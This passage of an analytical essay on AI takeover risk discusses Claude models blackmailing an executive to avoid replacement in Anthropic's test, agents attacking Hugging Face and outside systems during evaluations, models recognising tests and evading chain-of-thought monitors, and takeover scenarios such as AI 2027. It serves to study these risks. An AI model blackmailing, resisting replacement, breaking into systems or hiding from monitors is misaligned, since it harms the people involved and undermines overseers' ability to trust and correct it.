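Kutasov and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the Claude 4 models' blackmail in Anthropic's test, where a model reading a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, directly or through some unrelated task, but now mostly blame a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with no email or other tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated its instructions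 as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters.

In a related test, an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to a character called Claude. The model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

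The researchers then tried to change the model's expectations with documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and with fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. With a large, carefully made collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

Many of the stories described difficult conversations with users, and none was about blackmail. They included the AI character's reasons for its actions, which may be part of why they helped. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. This cut the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples included more reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

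These experiments show that new text, including new stories, can make a model behave better, but not that old stories made it behave badly. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. A direct test would train a capable model without the old stories and put it through the blackmail scenario. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* comes closest so far, but its training text lacked much more than stories, and it was too weak to manage an email inbox.

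Anthropic said only that it believed internet text about evil AI was the source of Claude's blackmail attempts, and such text includes much more than fiction. The claim became stronger as it spread. The headline of Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) refers to stories instead of internet text and omits that this was a belief.

It is also uncertain how long such lessons last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on documents that associated AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions. In Anthropic's experiments, the improvement lasted through further training, but that training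 was also meant to make the model harmless. The effect of good stories might fade if a company spends most of its later training on coding and mathematics.

### Does it matter if the AI is playing a part?

If models sometimes act out familiar plots, the result of a staged test may reflect how closely the scenario resembles such a plot, and reveal little about any general tendency to seek power. The blackmail test has a secret affair, a threat and a deadline, which make blackmail a predictable next step in the story.

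This would explain why Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed the executive even when its replacement shared its priorities. That result fits Bostrom's theory worst. Machines in stories resist being switched off, and the plot seldom depends on whether their replacement would do a good job.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the incentives and changing the plot. They might give a model the same chance to protect its goal in an accounts department where nobody is having an affair and it could block its replacement by leaving an invoice unpaid. If it misbehaved much less often, that would suggest the drama was responsible, provided the quieter option was just as likely to work.

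Imitation explains the attack on Hugging Face less well. Science fiction has few examples of hundreds of agents trying to fool an automated scorer, and the habits OpenAI's training had reinforced explain the attack more directly. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. Better stories might therefore prevent blackmail without stopping a system from breaking into other companies' servers to finish a task.

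The role-playing explanation is also less reassuring than it may sound, because an agent with a real email account can harm someone by sending a blackmail message even if it is only completing a scene. Real offices have affairs, layoffs and software replacements that could prompt the same role, and a business may rename its agent, which could weaken any protection the name Claude provides. Anthropic's researchers treat the blackmail test as a sign of a much broader failure. An agent that follows a plot might be harder to predict than one that pursues a goal, since it could do harm when it has nothing to gain.

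This reply shows that the behaviour is dangerous, but a takeover would require much more than one threatening email. Agents would have to work towards control for months, through many tasks that don't resemble dramatic scenes. If a dramatic scene triggers the misbehaviour, it may stop when the scene changes. It would be more worrying if a model kept playing the role from one task to the next, or if thousands of copies of the same model, all trained on the same stories, took it up at once.

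## Can a written scenario serve as a forecast?

Two widely read works from 2025 each use a story as part of their argument that AI takeover is a danger. The stories are meant to inform readers about the real future, so readers can fairly ask how likely the events are.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. By September OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person, and staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety work. A committee of company and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to itself, which soon advises most senior officials in Washington. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems, both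 misaligned, arrange what people take for a peace deal. Robot factories spread until humans are in the way, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the rest with drones. In a second ending, the committee slows AI development and humans stay in control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares include a shorter story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work on famous mathematics problems that were unsolved when the book came out. Sable does not reason in human language, so its plans are hard to read. It later copies itself to computers outside the company, gets money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. The survivors come to depend on AI for treatment and labour. Sable eventually becomes superintelligent and no longer needs people, who die out.

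### What the stories are made of

The Sable story has no dates and isn't based on a numerical model. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as one illustration of a conclusion they argue for in other chapters. *AI 2027* mixes illustration and forecast.

| Part of *AI 2027* | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Computing power and spending to the end of 2026 | Extrapolated trends |
| AI outperforms the best programmers in March 2027 | A model, with important settings chosen by judgement |
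| Superintelligence in December 2027 | A model, though the authors think the pace in 2027 could be up to five times faster or slower |
| Agent-4 wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown | Judgement |
| The theft and the 6–4 vote | Judgement, helped by about 25 tabletop exercises |
| Biological weapons in mid-2030 | A choice made to keep the story concrete |

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland explained how the forecasts related to the story. The computing forecasts came early and shaped the story more or less directly. The models of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later and mainly served to explain the authors' reasoning. Moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the authors changed little. When the writing began, 2027 was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's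 median estimate, but by publication his median had moved later.

AI 2027 lists several hypotheses about Agent-4's goals and uses the one its authors found most plausible. Lifland recalled giving that hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. The two-year wait between superintelligence and the killing had even less support, and he said the team had not thought much about the exact timing. Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, and the introduction credits him with "the fun parts of the story".

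### Why details make a story feel likelier

Yudkowsky points out that every added detail makes a story less probable, but people tend to judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a student, and asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In this example of the conjunction effect, 85 percent chose the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

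Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

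Suppose a takeover story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that every step so far has happened is 64 percent after two steps, 33 percent after five and 11 percent after ten. A reader who found each step convincing would probably underestimate the 89 percent chance that the story is wrong.

The probability of each step has to be estimated on the condition that all the steps before it have happened, because earlier steps can make later ones much more likely. For example, an AI system that has escaped and acquired money can much more easily find people to work for it. If the first step of a ten-step story has an 80 percent chance, and each of the other nine has a 95 percent chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of about 50 percent. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his six premises in the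 same way, but those premises were broad claims about what AI systems would do, while a scenario also includes details such as the month in which a theft happens.

Choosing the most likely event at every step can also leave a scenario with too few surprises. Lifland gave the example of a writer who thinks there is a 3 percent chance each month of something very strange happening. The best guess for any given month is that nothing strange will happen, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52 percent. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises, and that adding more would have given critics more to attack.

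### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the arithmetic that they are predicting the outcome, not the particular events in their story. Somebody who plays a much stronger chess player can't predict the moves but can still predict who will win. *AI 2027* makes a similar comparison when its AI systems become better strategists than people. It still describes specific moves, because simply saying that the AI found a way to win would have lost much of the project's value. Lifland calls the outcome "overdetermined" once misaligned AI systems run everything and everyone defers to them.

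If this is right, 11 percent is only the chance of reaching the ending by the route the story describes. If half of the futures that depart from the story reach the same ending some other way, the total chance of that ending is 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.5, or about 55 percent. If none do, it stays at 11 percent. The argument therefore depends mostly on futures the story does not describe.

In chess, past games provide good evidence about those other futures. Under the Elo rating system, which uses past results to predict future ones, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99 percent. Both players also start with equal pieces, and neither can change the rules.

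A gap in skill matters much less in some other contests. At noughts and crosses, any careful player can force a draw against a superintelligence. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good club player. In a contest with AI, people would start out controlling the power stations, the factories and the off switches. There are also no past games from which to calculate a rating.

The chess comparison is reasonable for the last part of *AI 2027*, when AI systems far more capable than any human run the weapons programmes and advise both governments. But it assumes what is in dispute if a reader doubts that such a gap in ability will open, that the AI's aims will conflict with people's, or that people will let it reach such a strong position. Suppose a reader gives each of those claims a 50 percent chance if the ones before it are true, and gives the AI a 99 percent chance of winning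 if all three are. The chance of a takeover by this route is then about 12 percent, and nearly all the doubt is about what happens before the contest starts. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue that a superintelligent AI's aims would conflict with people's, but the chess comparison doesn't support that argument.

*AI 2027* points out that its plot would still make sense if the AI had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. The story therefore depends less on an enormous gap in skill and more on officials who keep granting the AI power after a public warning. Lifland said the team had tried to write a hopeful ending that did not rely on solving alignment in two or three months, and had found nothing that seemed realistic. That is some evidence that many paths lead to disaster, though it could also reflect what one small group of like-minded writers could imagine.

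Extinction may not be overdetermined, even if loss of control is. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50 percent, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. *AI 2027* includes a scene of human extinction, but he recalled that many of his co-authors put the chance of extinction after a takeover close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario.

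### How the dated predictions fared

Unlike most takeover stories, *AI 2027* contains predictions that anyone can check. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published it, graded the first batch in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a separate check that MIT Technology Review made in December.

| Prediction | What happened |
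|---|---|
| A score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company earns at a rate of $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | The lead was about 0 to 2 months |
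| China starts merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The leading company earns $35 billion in 2026 | Anthropic had nearly reached that by October |
| The stock market rises 30% in 2026 | It did not |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in 2026 | No such protest took place |

The AI Futures Project combined the numerical predictions for 2025 and estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so ten months of the story took about fifteen months in reality. The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Nearly half of them were about computing power, and counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 percent. The project chose the method that gave the lower figure, which is a point in favour of its grading. It later raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Johannes Haus, a consultant who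 tracks 66 testable claims from the scenario, had put progress at about 70 percent until shortly before MIT Technology Review's check.

Kokotajlo told the magazine that the scenario "feels roughly on track". He judged that the speed-up METR estimated for Anthropic's research was roughly five months ahead of the story. That comparison is much less certain than the sales figures because METR's estimate had a wide range. In the story, AI was making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, so a figure near the bottom of METR's range would mean real progress was behind the story.

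James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute said the predictions about AI models had been good but those about AI's social and economic effects had been wrong. His assessment fits the predictions about the protest and the stock market, but not the one about revenue, which grew faster than forecast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have long argued that regulation and other bottlenecks will slow AI's effect on society. The missed predictions give their argument some support, though two years is a short time to judge it.

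Some forecasting errors matter more to the plot than others. A wrong stock market forecast hardly affects the takeover, but the plot depends on one American company being so far ahead that a single committee can decide whether to slow down. With several companies almost level, a 6–4 vote at one of them would settle much less. The story also has nothing like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Its chapter for that summer is about China's leaders, and Agent-4, which appears a year later, waits inside its data centre rather than breaking out.

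Other forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress by more than *AI 2027* overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred, and those who were too optimistic were mostly heads of AI companies. The linguist Emily Bender had called *AI 2027* "Big Tech fan fiction", and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called it fiction rather than science, but its account of AI capabilities up to late 2026 was more accurate than those descriptions suggest.

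### The model behind the date

The scenario's date for automated coding came with a model based on METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. In early 2026 the best systems could do about half of the software tasks that take an expert 14 hours. To reach tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours, the time horizon would have to double a little over seven more times. At four months per doubling, that would take about 29 months. If each doubling took a tenth less time than the one before, it would take about 21 months.

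Like the self-improvement equation with an exponent above 1, this second curve reaches infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months, whether the time horizon started at a minute or a day. That time depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shorten, and if each takes only 1 percent less time than the last, it is more than 33 years.

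The blogger titotal published the best-known critique of the model in 2025. It objected that the accelerating curve had little support in theory or past data and largely determined the result. Lifland accepts some of titotal's points and changed the model in response, but he rejects the view that such forecasting has little value. The authors pushed the model's median back by a year and a half in July 2025. They later corrected a graph whose curve did not come from the model.

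Lifland originally gave the accelerating curve a weight of 45 percent, the same as steady exponential growth, but now gives it about 90 percent. He reasons that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. This is a good argument that the curve must bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show when. Lifland set the bend mostly from his own estimate of how much harder each jump in task length would be, which he calls one of the method's biggest limitations.

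The authors' dates have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, was 2028 at publication and later became about 2030. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward the dates for a lower milestone, when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that a new AI model had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. A forecasting model that needs this kind of input still depends on its authors' judgement, though it records that judgement in a consistent form.

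The project has since added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo's median estimates are that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone is reached at 20 times normal speed. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If programmers now worked only 1.04 times as fast with AI, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, reaching the milestone would take about 44 months. Programmers are also poor judges of their own speed. In an early METR trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

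All three methods give similar dates, which the authors find somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the settings for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards the answers they expected.

### What nobody can score yet

In AI 2027, no AI system turns against its makers until Agent-4 does in September 2027, and the takeover comes almost three years later. AI 2027 also describes its forecasts up to 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because they could extend existing trends. Accuracy so far therefore supports its view of computing, spending and coding ability, but is weak evidence about what hidden goals AI systems will have or whether they could defeat humanity.

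Planners might still find the later chapters useful. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, recommend using AGI forecasts to organise scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A government could likewise use the story to ask who would have the authority to shut down a system like Agent-4, and whether that person would hear about the warning signs in time. It would still need a rough idea of the odds before spending much money, since no one can prepare for every conceivable disaster.

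The rest of the story may be harder to check against events. After the committee's vote, the AI behaves so well that most people conclude alignment has been solved, so years of good behaviour would fit both the disastrous ending and a happy one. MIT Technology Review also warned that companies may stop releasing their best models if those models become more valuable as internal tools, which could make its check the last one possible.

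Company insiders would have more evidence than the public. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as though it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Tools that read its internal activity also flag thoughts of deception, though they sometimes raise false alarms. A real company could run both tests on its own models, but the public would learn the results only if the company published them or someone leaked them to a newspaper, as happens in the story.

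## Which assumptions does each view need, and which can be tested?

Accounts of AI takeover mix claims that researchers can test today with claims that nobody could check until it was too late to prevent one. The table separates nine of these claims and treats the conflict model from fiction as a forecast.

| Assumption | Which accounts need it | What would count against it | When can anyone test it? |
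|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman ability is reachable | Technical and existential-risk, for a seizure of power; a gradual handover needs less | A long plateau despite rising investment | Now in single fields; overall, only by forecasting |
| AI systems have lasting goals | Technical, for a seizure; fiction | Agents that carry no aim from one task to the next | Now over days or weeks; over years, only on stronger systems |
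| Those goals diverge from people's | Technical, existential-risk and fiction | Agents that keep to what people intended even when they think nobody is checking | Now in part; decisively, only on stronger systems |
| Power is useful to them | Technical, for a seizure; fiction | Extra access seldom helps agents, or they leave it alone when it would | Now, on a small scale |
| Society fails to respond | Technical, above all on the slow routes; existential-risk | Companies or governments withdraw profitable systems after a warning shot | Partly now, from incidents and exercises; otherwise by forecasting |
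| The loss is permanent | Existential-risk | A realistic way for people to regain control | Only by forecasting |
| The loss outweighs other concerns | Existential-risk, as a case for priority | No observation, only an argument about values | Not at all, because it is a value judgement |
| The machine is hostile | Fiction | Harmful agents whose records show interest only in their task | Now |
| The sides are evenly matched | Fiction | One side quickly pulls far ahead | Only on stronger systems |

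No account needs all nine assumptions, so evidence against one may not affect some accounts. For example, if agents never kept an aim beyond a single task, the argument that AI might seize power would be much weaker, but companies could still hand their decisions over to such agents.

### Hostility and even odds

Only the conflict model has to assume that the machine is hostile, and the evidence so far goes against this. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, examined three sets of incidents from the summer of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed focused on completing a task, or appearing to complete it, rather than on any broader goal. The case that worried IST most came from cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent tried to get malicious code into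 an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve the code. Most people would call a human who did this malicious, but the agent's task is enough to explain what it did.

A long war requires AI to stay near human strength for years, while the fast route to takeover requires AI to surpass it quickly, so evidence for either assumption is evidence against the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

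One forecast about AI's ability may already be testable. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a claimed proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and written in the proof-checking language Lean. A solution by 2040 was 2.7 times as probable on the first forecast as on the second, so if the proof holds, it favours the faster view. It would also make a long period of parity look less likely, though it wouldn't settle who would win a war, which also depends on fuel and factories.

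### Response, permanence and value

The slow routes depend heavily on society failing to respond. The fast route depends on this less because it leaves little time for a response. Officials did react to the July attack. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. In earlier tabletop exercises, held in April and June 2025, IST simulated an AI system slipping out of control at a leading company and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the systems could do. Neither piece of evidence covers the hard case, in which a government has to withdraw a system that is making a lot of money.

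Whether a takeover would be permanent is even harder to study. Nobody can run an experiment on whether people could win back control after decades without it. Researchers can only forecast, for instance, whether the machines would still need human labour or would make mistakes that people could exploit.

*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises on each side into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Evidence can't settle the moral or definitional premises, but people can agree on definitions, and much depends on them. In a 2023 survey described by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap reflects the time companies need to put a new ability to use, but two people quoting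 different dates from the survey could easily think they disagreed about the technology.

### What 81 papers leave out

The slow routes depend so much on society that one would expect academic papers on existential risk to discuss it. To check, Bareis and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, on 27 September 2024 and found 233 entries. After they removed duplicates and papers that dealt with the subject only in passing, 81 remained, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one. The team asked how each paper defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and which material, institutional and economic conditions it considered.

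Almost none of the reviewed papers considered economic or physical constraints on AI. Most treat AI as an independent agent whose abilities grow, without accounting for the cost of chips and data centres. The reviewers name several present-day constraints that no paper took as a starting point, such as the international contest over chips, financial bubbles and the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few hands. Thorstad was one of the exceptions, because his case against explosive growth includes the difficulty of making ever smaller transistors. Leggett compared runaway AI to the corporate market, which in his view already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal, a return on capital.

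The paper ignores who owns the computers, which is a serious gap because it leaves little basis for judging whether anyone could switch them off.

The gap is probably smaller in the wider debate. Christiano and Critch published their slow scenarios, which are largely about companies and regulators, as online posts outside both databases, and *Gradual Disempowerment* came out after the search. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases miss some views. They mainly have critics of existential-risk research in mind, but the databases also miss some of the more socially detailed work by people who take the risk seriously.

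### Can anyone disprove a takeover?

Bareis and colleagues also say that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved. This is a premise in their methods section, not a finding from the 81 papers, and it shaped how they read those papers.

The claim that "an AI system will one day take over" has no deadline, so no number of peaceful years could refute it. Adding a date, as Carlsmith does with 2070, helps only a little. Suppose one person gives a takeover by 2070 a 5 percent chance and another gives it 50 percent. No takeover by then would be 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, times as likely on the first view, so more than forty years of waiting would provide slightly less than one bit of evidence by Yudkowsky's measure.

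The separate premises are easier to test. If an argument needs all of its steps, refuting one defeats it. Researchers could defeat Dung's argument by showing that strong misaligned systems do not seek power, and would not have to wait until 2100 to do it. People might still lose control in a way that does not depend on that step. Confirming the argument is harder because its conclusion is about systems that do not exist yet.

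So "disproved" is the less well supported half of the verdict. Bareis and colleagues also call these futures speculative "wishful worries" rather than plausible trajectories that policymakers must prioritise, which goes further than their evidence. Papers that leave out chips and elections make incomplete arguments, but their predictions may still be right.

### When a model recognises the test

Testing the premises about goals and power requires assuming that a model behaves in the test roughly as it would elsewhere, which is becoming harder to believe. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the scenario it has been given, such as recognising that the scenario is an alignment test. OpenAI considers metagaming harmless in itself, but a model would need it to get around monitoring.

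OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In the highlights that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. It also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes equal scores to mean that developers are losing ground.

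Test results for GPT-6 Astra were already hard to interpret because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time in one test, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That may be a real and large improvement. But Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded almost nothing from the low rates of misbehaviour it measured, because the model so often mentioned being tested. GPT-6 Astra also wrote down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may have recognised other tests without writing that it had.

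The more often a model recognises tests, the less a pass should reassure the tester. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test. If such a model recognises one test in five, it will pass a single trial only 20 percent of the time, and a pass should lower the tester's estimate from 50 percent to 17 percent. If it recognises nine in ten, a pass should lower the estimate only to 47 percent. Repeating the trial adds little if the model recognises it for the same reason each time.

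Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They measured each model's ability to tell tests from real use separately from its tendency to do so. The distinction is useful because a model that can spot a test may seldom do so. The researchers could read the full chains of thought of the three Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, so even a government institute could not check every model equally closely.

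A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. IST reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling developers to install a software package that did not exist. It opened an account and published one, which then ran on fifteen real computers unconnected with the test. Claude had reasoned that this would be an attack and "not okay" on the real internet, but then decided that the environment was simulated. A model that attacks systems it believes are simulated might therefore leave them alone if it knew they were real, so bad test results are hard to interpret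 as well as good ones.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Those three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would find no such incident 96 times out of 100. Even with more tests, a model in wide use will be used in situations that no tester thought of. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

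Greater ability also changes what a system stands to gain from attempting a takeover. A system too weak to succeed would gain nothing by trying, so it would hold back even if its values were bad. Holding back would reveal much about a system's values only if it could succeed, and testing such a system by giving it the opportunity would risk an actual takeover.

Researchers can partly test whether stronger systems will seek power by tempting models with small amounts of it. They could leave a budget or a password where a model could take it unnoticed, and see whether successive models leave it alone as they get better at hiding what they do. If misbehaviour kept falling as that ability rose, that would be real evidence against the premise that stronger systems will seek power. But Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents that have random goals, including those with little interest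 in a modest increase, so a model that ignores a password might still seek power on that scale.

### Nobody to hold the inquiry

Investigators can examine the wreckage of an air crash and use what they learn to make other aircraft safer. People could not learn from a completed AI takeover in this way, because either everyone would be dead or the machines in charge would control the evidence.

This also makes the historical record misleading. However dangerous the past was, people looking back will never find a takeover that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to look. The absence of such takeovers is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a bridge's record of never collapsing.

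It also leaves forecasters without a way to check their accuracy. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about one in ten such days, which anyone can check by counting. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). They also mention an older finding, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked.

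### What would change a sceptic's mind?

People who warn of an AI takeover often have to say what would prove them wrong, and it is fair to ask the same of their critics.

Thorstad, quoted by Bareis and colleagues, argues that the growth claims behind an intelligence explosion are extraordinary and need "correspondingly extraordinary evidence". He bases his doubts on slowing hardware growth and falling research productivity, so a sustained acceleration in AI research would count against his view. But asking for extraordinary evidence doesn't set a threshold, and a critic who doesn't say how much acceleration would be enough can always ask for more.

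Bareis and colleagues offer a checklist for assessing papers on existential risk. One excellent item is what would count, in a paper's account, as proof that AGI has arrived and that people have lost control. But the checklist includes no finding that would make the reviewers themselves more worried. Other items concern a paper's tone and whether its authors profit from attention. These are good reasons to read a paper carefully, but they cannot show whether its predictions are true.

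Yann LeCun's claim is easier to disprove. According to Sarma and colleagues, he argues that language models that produce text one piece at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. If such a model planned and completed months of varied work without help, his view would be very hard to defend.

The same demand applies to the other side. Someone who treats bad behaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as concealment is not testing their view. Mowshowitz's claim that equal scores indicate a decline would be open to this objection without separate evidence that models detect tests more often, but OpenAI's findings provide some.

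### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. All 11 concerned participants were experts, recruited through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. For eight weeks they read background material, debated online and by video, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

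Their main job was to find cruxes, which here meant questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's estimate as much as possible. In one example from the study, a concerned participant starts at 25 percent and gives some event a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7. Weighted by their chances, the two later figures average out at the present one:

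0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

Each side's current estimate has to match the estimate it expects to hold, on average, after learning an event's outcome, because anyone who expects to end up lower on average should lower their estimate now. So if both sides give an event the same chance, they cannot expect its outcome to bring them closer together on average. They can expect that only from an event whose likelihood they also disagree about.

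The crux expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that AI systems could act independently in certain ways, including resisting deactivation in the wild. Participants could expect the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by roughly 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Even this question was ambiguous, because resisting deactivation could mean renting servers from several companies, so that one copy could restart another, or breaking into secure data centres, which is far harder.

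After eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Debate does not seem to have caused much of this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, which means they were revising the assumption that society fails to respond.

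Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not explain their disagreement. They agreed more about the distant future than one would guess from those numbers. The median probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years was 30 percent among the sceptics and 40 percent among the concerned group. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many animal species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. It is hard to think of an event before 2030 that would show which starting point is right.

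These figures are a poor measure of takeover risk. The study counted only extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the world's population stayed under a million or its economy stayed under $1 trillion a year. Permanent machine rule under which people lived comfortably would not have counted, so someone could accept the sceptics' 0.12 percent and still think a takeover likely. The study also took place three years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and its 22 hand-picked participants cannot represent experts in general. Still, the sceptics were not complacent. One called a 1 percent risk high, and another participant saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent.

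### Warning signs agreed in advance

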